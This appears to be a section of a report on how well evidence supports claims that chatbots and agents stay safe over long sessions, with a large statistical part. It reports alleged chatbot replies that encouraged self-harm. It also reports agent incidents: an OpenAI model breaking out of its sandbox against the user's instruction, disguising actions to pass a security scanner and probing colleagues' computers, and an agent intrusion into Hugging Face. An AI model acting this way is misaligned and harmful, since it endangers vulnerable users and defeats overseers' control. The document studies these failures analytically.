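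After the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings 66.2% of the time and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time. In 9.9% of cases, or about seven, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. With so few cases, the true rate for users like these could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%, and the range should be wider still because several of the messages may come from the same person. The paper gives two different figures, 33% and 17%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts after users expressed them. Moore described the conversations about self-harm and violence as "edge cases" within the group, Futurism reported.

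In the analysis most relevant to claims about long sessions, the researchers predicted how many messages would follow each message, using that message's features and its position in the conversation. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message from either side that expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after one in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

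The paper suggests that safeguards in these areas may weaken as conversations grow, but this analysis can't show that. If a message comes halfway through a conversation and 50 messages remain, the conversation has about 100 messages. Holding position fixed therefore mostly means comparing conversations by total length. Romance might keep people talking, long conversations might lead to romance, or lonely people might be more prone to both. The researchers say that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues later came closer to isolating the effect of length by giving models the same user message with and without 350 earlier messages.

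Starting a new conversation did not always end a spiral. Some users developed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. One asked the chatbot to write a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many later conversations and kept revising it. A developer that relies on a fresh context to restore normal behavior should therefore also test conversations that open with text from earlier ones.

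Other evidence either overlaps with the same small group or doesn't give the total number of people from which the cases came. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had lost touch with reality after heavy chatbot use. Moore and colleagues say that many participants in this companion study were also in theirs, and that these participants' accounts matched their logs. This makes the 19 histories more credible but does not add a second sample. Olsen and colleagues, whom Moore and colleagues cite, reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The Human Line Project says it has received 350 cases.

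None of this evidence can separate the effects of heavy use from the reasons for it. Distress may lead people to talk to a chatbot for longer. A study that follows the same people over time can establish whether the distress or the heavy use came first, but something else in a person's life may still have caused both. Randomly assigning people to different amounts of use would remove that problem, but assigning anyone to an amount that researchers expect to be harmful would be unethical.

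Randomized trials have so far been more informative about benefits. Moore and colleagues cite one in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a generative AI therapy chatbot had significantly greater improvement in symptoms than those on a waiting list. The trial varied access to the chatbot, not session length. The chatbot's developer could cite the trial as evidence of benefit, but it wouldn't support a claim that a general-purpose chatbot is safe after 300 messages.

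### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI before the company made its statement about long conversations. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), describes what the family found in his ChatGPT history. Its claims are allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and confided in it about his anxiety later that fall. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, and he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The complaint says ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell letter. It says ChatGPT also recommended outside help, but then continued the discussion. When ChatGPT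 declined to answer a question, it sometimes suggested an innocent purpose for asking, and it answered once he gave that purpose as his own.

OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. The complaint alleges that no safeguard ever ended a conversation. On his last night, Adam uploaded a photograph showing his preparations, and the software scored it at 0% for self-harm risk.

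The complaint also cites documentation in which OpenAI says the software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If 0.05% of messages concern suicide, as OpenAI later estimated, software that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% of messages correctly. To judge a safeguard, a reader needs to know what share of dangerous messages it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

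In its 25 November 2025 answer, OpenAI said the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that these referrals were to crisis resources and trusted people. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. It further argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

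The two accounts of ChatGPT's replies are compatible. A chatbot can refer someone to a hotline 100 times and still give dangerous answers, sometimes in the same reply. A test that checked only for mentions of a crisis line would pass a reply that did both. Even if OpenAI is right about every referral, that would support the claim that ChatGPT directs people at risk to help, but not that it withholds harmful information.

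It is also unclear what the case shows about session length. The complaint's totals cover about seven months and many conversations, with ChatGPT's memory feature on. The flagged messages became more frequent, but so did Adam's messages in general, and his condition worsened. Separating these factors would require comparing how often ChatGPT's replies to similar messages from Adam failed at different points within single conversations, which the complaint does not do.

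OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, suggests that the company originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in those tests, but 73.5% in newer tests that used dialogues of several turns. Adam's family argues that the earlier method concealed the danger. The newer tests may also have contained harder requests, so the extra turns may not account for the whole difference. Still, the perfect score on single prompts was no basis for a claim about conversations like Adam's.

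In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and the parties were disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

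One of the newer lawsuits concerns events after OpenAI's October 2025 improvements. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that two words associated with the boy's philosophical preoccupations came up 32 times in three sessions. If true, the allegations would contradict a claim that the update had solved the problem, but not OpenAI's statement that poor replies had become 65% less frequent, since a reduced rate still leaves some failures.

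### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Agents can fail over long runs even when no vulnerable user is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI described such failures in its own use of a new general-purpose model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI first gave a limited group of its staff monitored access. The model then did things that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught.

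In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions said to submit them to a public website, and the model followed those instead. A sandbox, software meant to confine an agent, should have blocked outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one. Earlier models had given up at this point.

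The model would have passed a test that ended after half an hour and recorded only whether the sandbox held. The failure became visible only because the run was long enough, though the model's tendencies may have been the same from the start. This is different from drift because a longer session can expose the failure without changing the model's behavior.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cited it. One of these came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same contest.

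In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. It disclosed this in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI cites this case as a reason to monitor whole trajectories.

After these and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

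- It turned the observed failures into new tests. Models that improved on these tests then also behaved more safely in production.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which it says kept the model aligned for longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done during a long session.

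OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following several weeks.

A replay is a sensible test because it uses situations known to cause trouble in real use. But it covers only failures that someone has already noticed, and OpenAI pointed out that the model did not always attempt the same action again. If a replay produces no failures, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may simply have behaved differently. OpenAI gave no counts for the replay or the original incidents, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate before or after the changes.

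The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because the command timed out. In another, the model explored other computers on OpenAI's network without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some belonging to other employees. A customer whose agent did the same on a busy company network might rate these cases as more severe, though both seem minor judged by outcome.

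OpenAI's account is quite good evidence that the company monitored a new kind of model, found failures, stopped, and tested its changes before resuming. It is weaker evidence of how often the model now breaks its user's instructions on a two-day run. A few weeks without a serious incident are encouraging, but how much they show depends on how many long runs took place and how much the monitor missed.

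### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets. At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible.

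OpenAI then said that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model not yet released, had driven the intrusion during an internal evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agent system carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. Hugging Face's 17,000 reconstructed events would average about six a minute if they took place over 48 hours, too many for a person to review one by one.

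In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. That may well be true, but it is weaker evidence than a record of production guardrails stopping a comparable run, because it is a claim about what would have happened under other conditions.

The intrusion shows that a test environment cannot be assumed to contain everything that happens during a test. It does not refute a claim about OpenAI's released products, because the company had reduced the safeguards. Axios reported OpenAI's admission on 21 July, one day after the company had written that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access to its long-running model. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one covered internal use with the new safeguards in place, not OpenAI's models in general.

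### What one case or one average can support

One documented case can refute a guarantee, but only if it falls within the guarantee's wording. OpenAI's August 2025 statement about automatic blocking covers only the replies that its classifiers identify. The moderation scores in the Raine complaint are for Adam's messages to ChatGPT, so even the 23 flagged with over 90% confidence would not strictly contradict the statement. To contradict it, the family would need to show that a classifier had identified one of ChatGPT's replies and that Adam received it anyway.

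A single case, however serious, can't show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many comparable sessions ended without harm. The 350 cases submitted to the Human Line Project can't show this either, since most people who use chatbots would never contact such a group, whether or not they had been harmed. Cases are most useful for finding failures that testers had not thought of, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. The developer can then create many similar sessions and measure how often the failure occurs in them.

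Traffic averages have the opposite weakness. They do provide a rate, but failures in the longest sessions may hardly affect it. In the following invented example, an update reduces failures in the first 100 replies of a conversation and does nothing for later ones:

| Position in conversation | Number of replies | Failures before update | Failures after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 replies | 980,000 | 29,400 (3%) | 8,820 (0.9%) |
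| Later replies | 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) | 2,000 (10%) |
| All | 1,000,000 | 31,400 (3.1%) | 10,820 (1.1%) |

The developer could truthfully announce that failures had fallen by 66%. Even if the failure rate for later replies had risen from 10% to 12%, failures would have fallen by 64% overall. There is no evidence of such a pattern behind OpenAI's figures, but the figures don't rule it out.

Averaging by conversation or by user can hide long sessions even more. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the longer half of the conversations contained at least 91% of the messages, but an average per conversation would give both halves equal weight. An average per user would give Adam Raine the same weight as any other user, however much he used the system.

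A developer can avoid these problems by reporting the failure rate and the number of sessions for each range of session length. In most products, the longest range will contain the fewest sessions, so its failure rate, which matters most for a claim about long sessions, will be the least certain.

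## How many long sessions a claim needs behind it

Suppose a developer runs 20 sessions of 500 replies each and finds no failures. A model that fails in one long session out of eight would still pass this test about 7% of the time, because the test covers only 20 sessions. The 10,000 good replies therefore don't justify a claim that the model is 99.9% reliable in long sessions.

### What a clean test supports

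If a model fails in a share p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance that n sessions all pass is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A model that failed in 1% of sessions would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. After 300 clean sessions, the developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1%, but not a rate below 0.1% or a rate of zero.

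A few failures don't rule out a claim, but they make it more expensive:

| Claimed failure rate per session | Sessions needed if none fails | If one fails | If two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 474 | 630 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

A set of 3,000 chats with 150 model replies each contains 450,000 replies, which a large developer can simulate. If the sessions are two-day agent runs, 3,000 of them add up to more than 16 years of running time, although many can run in parallel.

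The developer also has to choose the number of sessions in advance. If it finds a failure, trains the model to avoid it and reruns the same 300 sessions, a clean result shows that the fix worked on those sessions but no longer supports a claim of "below 1%" for new ones.

### From replies to sessions

Developers often report failure rates per reply, but small risks add up over a long session. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each reply, independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in T replies is 1 − 0.999^T, or about 39% for T = 500.

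| Risk per reply | 50 replies | 150 replies | 500 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 14% | 39% |
| 1% | 39% | 78% | 99% |

For fewer than 1% of 500-reply sessions to contain a failure, the model would need a failure risk of about 1 in 50,000 per reply. If the risk varies from reply to reply, the chance of at least one failure in a session of T replies is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_T), where p_i is the risk at reply i. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for the chance that at least one of many separate queries to a model produces a dangerous answer.

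Turns in one session are not independent, however, because a model tends to follow its own earlier replies, so one bad reply makes others more likely. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for such dependence by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions, each in one continuous conversation. They compared a statistical model that treats the answers as independent with one in which the session moves between hidden states that differ in reliability. The hidden-state model predicted later answers better for Claude on reading questions and for GPT-5.2 on programming questions. The researchers conclude that assuming independence may make reliability estimates overconfident. The questions were unrelated to safety, so the size of the effect on safety-related behavior is unknown.

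Dependence between failures can change the number of failed sessions without changing the failure rate per reply. In 1,000 sessions of 500 replies each, a failure rate of 0.1% per reply produces 500 bad replies. If they occur independently, about 394 sessions will contain at least one. If they come in runs of ten, at most 50 sessions will. All 500 could fall in one session or be spread over 500 different ones, so the same rate per reply is compatible with a failure rate per session of anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Developers can determine the rate per session only by counting the sessions that contain a failure.

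Treating replies as independent also makes error bars too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) showed this for tests that ask several questions about the same passage. On one such test, DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for the grouping. This threefold increase means the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. For long sessions, the equivalent is to report the number of sessions alongside the number of replies. Reani and colleagues' 90,000 replies, for example, came from 900 conversations.

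Sessions can also be related to each other. Those 900 conversations used only 100 scripts, and the 589 stretches of conversation in *DelusionEval* came from 18 people. A developer that runs 300 sessions by repeating ten scenarios 30 times each learns a lot about those scenarios but may have little more than ten independent observations of how the model handles new ones.

Xingyu Zhao's *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an invented example of a claim about whole conversations. A company will accept a customer-service chatbot only if serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes. The unit is one conversation, and the company defines beforehand how a conversation can end and whether handing the customer to a person counts as success. The failure rate in the test is 1.8%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.9%, so the company does not accept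 the chatbot. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give about these figures. At the same failure rate, the company would need roughly 1,500 conversations to bring the upper bound below 2.5%.

### When users leave early

A single failure rate doesn't show when the failures happen. For that, a developer needs the survival curve, S(t), which is the share of sessions with no failure up to and including turn t. It depends on the hazard, h(t), the chance that a session fails at turn t if it has not failed before:

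S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to nine models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight attempts to talk them out of it. The hazard, which is the risk that a model still holding its correct answer would abandon it at the next attempt, rose sharply when a user's message differed abruptly in content from the one before.

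In a product, most sessions end long before turn 500. A session that ends without a failure after 40 replies is evidence about those 40 replies only. Statisticians call it censored, and the usual way to include it is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. This works out what share of the sessions still running at each point got past it without a failure, then multiplies the shares. In the following invented example, all users who leave do so at the end of a range:

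| Model replies | Sessions still running at the start | First failures | Sessions that end without failure | Share that get through | S(t) at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 1,000 | 20 | 680 | 98% | 98% |
| 51–150 | 300 | 15 | 235 | 95% | 93% |
| 151–500 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 84% |

Of the 1,000 sessions, 40 failed, so the developer could truthfully report a failure rate of 4%. But someone who continues to 500 replies has an estimated 16% chance of encountering a failure. That estimate is rough because the last range contains only 50 sessions, and five failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%.

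The method also assumes that people who leave would have been as likely to meet a failure, had they stayed, as those who do stay. This is doubtful for chatbots. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations went on more than twice as long after romantic messages, so the people still talking at reply 500 are probably not typical. Without the assumption, S(500) could be anywhere from 4.5%, if every user who left would have met a failure later, to 96%, if none would.

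A developer can avoid the problem in an offline evaluation by running every simulated session to the full length. The developer then has to argue that its simulated users, which never leave out of boredom, resemble the real people who stay for long sessions.

### Sessions longer than the test

A test can fail to measure behavior in long sessions even if no session ends early. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports survival curves for ten-turn dialogues and treats those still safe at the end as censored, so the curves don't show how long those dialogues would have stayed safe after turn ten.

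The same is true of a developer that tests 50 replies and makes a claim about 500. S(500) equals S(50) multiplied by the share of surviving sessions that also get through replies 51 to 500, and the test provides no data on that share. If 98% of sessions survive 50 replies, the share that survives 500 could be about 82% (if the hazard stays the same), 68% (if it doubles after reply 50) or 98% (if it drops to zero).

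Even if the risk of failure is the same at every reply, a developer who tests only short sessions can make only a weaker claim about longer ones. After 300 sessions of 50 replies without a failure, the developer can conclude that fewer than 1% of sessions fail within 50 replies, but only that fewer than about 10% fail within 500.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that AI agents face a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Success would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and each agent would have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the hazard declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that got through the first hours of a long session would face a lower risk of failure in each later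 hour.

However, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curves behind this conclusion can't establish it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. For example, if 500 sessions have a 5% risk of failure at every reply and another 500 have none, the average risk at the first reply is 2.5%. After 50 replies, only about 38 of the risky sessions have not failed, so the average risk among all remaining sessions is below 0.4%, even though no session has become safer.

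Ruiqi Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If the hazard is constant, completing a task twice is as hard as completing one twice as long, so the share of tasks an agent completes in both of two runs should equal its success rate on tasks of double the length. If the share is higher, the hazard must be rising within tasks. Zhao tried this on public data from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. In the older of two data releases, the results for the five most capable models suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the results depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take humans.

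These results rest on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. In particular, longer tasks may be harder for agents than the human times suggest. The results also concern success at tasks, not violations of a safety rule, but the practical advice still applies to safety. A developer that wants to know whether risk rises during a session should run the same scenarios repeatedly, at several lengths. It would still need an argument for any claim about sessions longer than those it tested. Extending a smooth curve seems a weak argument, given the abrupt changes that Sterna and colleagues saw on day 21.

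### Hard cases and everyday use

OpenAI's October 2025 model complied with policy in 91% of cases on a hard test about suicide and self-harm, and about a million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Multiplying the remaining 9% by a million would not give the number of people ChatGPT harms each week, because OpenAI chose the test cases that models were likely to fail, the 9% is a share of replies rather than people, and a reply that breaks policy doesn't always cause harm.

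OpenAI also can't quote 91% as ChatGPT's everyday reliability. Most real conversations are easier, so the usual reliability per reply may be much higher, but the share of long conversations without any failure may be lower.

Xingyu Zhao traces this confusion to two purposes of testing. Engineers who want to find faults look for difficult cases, while those who want to estimate reliability need cases in the same proportions as users produce them. A 1984 study of large IBM programs found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Developers therefore can't work out a failure rate from a list of failures they found and fixed, however long it is.

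A developer can use results from hard sessions to estimate a model's failure rate in everyday use if it knows how common those sessions are. If a model fails in 10% of hard sessions and 0.1% of ordinary ones, its overall failure rate is about 0.2% when hard sessions make up 1% of use, and about 0.6% when they make up 5%.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI directly compared hard tests with real traffic. They took real ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply with one from a new model, and used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. When the real rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's set of challenging prompts covers only the kinds involving disallowed content. For those, the forecasts from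 real conversations were right 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%, only slightly better than chance.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of the rates of misbehavior were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in forecasting how often the model would use a browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

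The method has a more basic limitation for long sessions, because Williams and colleagues simulated only the next reply. If the new model writes reply 300, an older model has written the 299 before it, so the simulation misses any drift that the new model's own earlier replies would have caused. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but they don't report results for hundreds of turns.

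### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are so serious that they would matter even if they happened in only one in a million sessions. A developer that simulates a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Estimating how often a rare failure occurs takes even more data than showing that it is rare. By the rule of three, 300,000 trials without a failure would support a claim of "below 1 in 100,000". *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take about 10 million trials. The paper's alternative, which needs fewer trials, is to learn where failures concentrate, sample more heavily there and correct the estimate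 for the uneven sampling. On benchmark tasks with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, this reduced the standard error to about 1% of the estimate.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures that never occurred in testing. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that it elicits the dangerous behavior. This probability is often tiny but not zero. They convert the ten highest probabilities to scores, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the number of queries they would expect to need to find one that bad. They then extend the line to forecast the worst case among a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of their tests on misuse.

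This assumes that real users send the same kinds of queries as the test. It also extends the results to more queries, not to longer sessions. A developer could treat a whole session as one query, but it would have to run each scenario many times to estimate p. Running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each, with 150 replies per run, would require 15 million replies.

Later work estimates the rates of rarer behaviors with fewer evaluations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare behavior in steps. If a tenth of prompts pass a mild threshold, a tenth of those pass a stricter one and a tenth of those pass the strictest, the probability of passing the strictest is 0.1%. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4, produced extremely long answers. But the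 prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

### Grader errors

All of these calculations assume that the grader is right. But false alarms can far outnumber real failures, as in the earlier example of a detector for psychosis. Suppose 0.01% of sessions contain a real failure, and the grader catches 95% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of the good sessions (its specificity). In a million sessions, it will flag about 1,095, of which only 95, or about 9%, will contain real failures.

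In principle, a developer can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, the formula gives the correct rate of 0.01%. But if the false-alarm rate were 0.09% instead of 0.10%, the same flags would imply a true rate of 0.02%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.11% would give a negative result. People would have to check nearly 400,000 good sessions by hand to know the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points.

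It is much less work for people to read only the 1,095 flagged sessions. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the five failures the grader missed, which are among almost a million other sessions. If reviewers read 3,000 of those and find no failures, they have shown only that fewer than 0.1% of sessions contain a missed failure, and 0.1% is ten times the rate the developer is trying to measure.

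A grader that judges each reply separately is more likely to wrongly flag a longer session. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reply and independent errors, it would flag 39% of 500-reply sessions that contain no failures. Missed failures weaken the claim that a test with no flagged sessions can support. If a grader catches only half of all failed sessions, 300 sessions without a flag support a claim that the failure rate is below 2%, not below 1%.

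### When the evidence expires

A test result applies to the configuration the developer tested. Xingyu Zhao says this configuration includes the model's weights, the system prompt, filters, document retrieval and the routing of requests between models. A change to any of these, or to who uses the product, can invalidate the result. A new grader can change the measured rate even if the product stays the same.

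Memory belongs on this list too, since a short profile of the user made Claude Sonnet 4 far more sycophantic in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's June 2026 models got worse at handling conversations about suicide, and a system prompt largely fixed the problem. Each change made earlier test results out of date. Rates can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed when the next model replaced it, although system prompt updates may explain part of this.

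Retesting after every update is expensive, but the developer can reduce the cost by running the old and new versions on the same scenarios and analyzing the differences in their scores. In Miller's worked example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the comparison by a third. Sessions with the old version can support a claim about the new one only if the developer has good reason to think the new version is no worse.

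In the following table, X is a specific failure, such as giving self-harm instructions, and the sessions are independent and representative of the use that the claim covers:

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "X occurs in fewer than 1% of sessions of up to 150 replies" | 300 sessions of 150 replies without X, or 474 with one case | Longer sessions; failures the grader missed |
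| "X occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions" | 30,000 sessions without X, with people checking every flag and a sample of the rest | Failures the grader missed; users who behave differently from those in the test |
| "99.9% of replies comply with our policy" | The rate, the number of sessions and an error bar that allows for grouping | The share of sessions with at least one bad reply |
| "The model remains safe over 500 replies" | A survival curve up to reply 500, with the number of sessions still running at each length | What happens after reply 500; whether users who left early differed from those who stayed |
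| "Safer than the previous model in long sessions" | Both models tested on the same scenarios, at the same lengths and with the same grader | Whether either model is safe enough |
| "X has become 65% less common in use" | Rates in real traffic before and after, by session length, with the grader's false-alarm rate | What caused the fall; the longest sessions, if there are few of them |
| "Safe for long-term users" | Many sessions per user, with the product's own memory and system prompt switched on | Longer periods of use than the test covered; the next update |
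| "The model never does X" | No number of sessions is enough | Whether the next session will be the first counterexample |

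## What system cards report about long sessions

System cards grew out of model cards, short documents that describe what a machine-learning model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. A group of mostly Google researchers proposed model cards in 2019. In March 2023, OpenAI used the name "system card" for a longer report on the risks of GPT-4, and several other developers now publish one with each major model. Readers looking for the evidence behind a claim about long sessions will normally start there.

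Recent system cards include tests of extended conversations, and some of the results are informative. For most of these tests, though, the cards don't give the length of the conversations, so the results are hard to use as evidence about sessions of any particular length.

### Tests with simulated users

OpenAI's main test of this kind covers mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A language model plays a realistic but adversarial user and responds to what the tested model writes. A grader judges every reply from the tested model, and the score is the share that comply with policy. In OpenAI's standard tests, the grader judges only the final reply to a prepared conversation. OpenAI reports this test in the card it published with GPT-5.6, in the GPT-6 Astra card, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),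 which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

The two kinds of test can disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions of that model that went into ChatGPT in August, includes these scores for self-harm:

| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared conversations, final reply only | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Simulated users, every reply | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

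Testing only on the prepared conversations would have missed an increase in policy violations. On those conversations, the August model did about as well as the one it replaced, but with simulated users, the share of replies that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%.

OpenAI reported that the decline was statistically significant but released the model. It had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, and it promised to investigate why the two results differed. The simulated users are adversarial, so the decline may be limited to situations that rarely arise. But an online experiment averages over all traffic, so the longest conversations may hardly affect its result. A breakdown by conversation length would have helped to settle the question. For the simulated users, this would have required no new testing, because the grader had already judged every reply.

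In the next card, OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas of the simulated-user test. If OpenAI compared Astra with the August version of Sol, then given the decline, Astra could have done better than Sol in the self-harm area and still have done worse than GPT-5.5 Instant did in June.

The August card doesn't give a sample size for this test, but the results allow a rough guess. OpenAI treats the fall in the emotional reliance score, from 98.9% to 96.1%, as not significant. A fall of that size would be significant at the usual 5% level with about 240 independent replies from each model. So the test had either fewer replies than that or replies so closely related that they gave no more information than 240 independent ones. That is a small sample for a product that, by OpenAI's count, more than a billion people use each week.

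### Jailbreaks and agents

OpenAI tests Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns. The Astra card reports how often the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, for different values of n. This is a demanding measure, and the attackers were quite different from those used in training. But n counts attempts, and an attempt could take three messages or 300, so readers can't tell from this measure how long the "longer trajectories" are in OpenAI's claim about Astra's robustness.

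Two of the tests of whether Astra respects restrictions begin just after something has blocked the agent. In one, a second model has refused permission for a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal 5% of the time and Astra never did. In the other, the agent has run into a barrier such as an access error, which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around 64% of the time and Astra 19%. These are large improvements on tests that OpenAI built after it finished training Astra. The tests show how the model reacts right after a refusal, but a user who leaves an agent alone for two days also needs to know whether it still respects that refusal on the second day.

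The card also describes a much larger exercise. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and found about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as with Sol. OpenAI treats this result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

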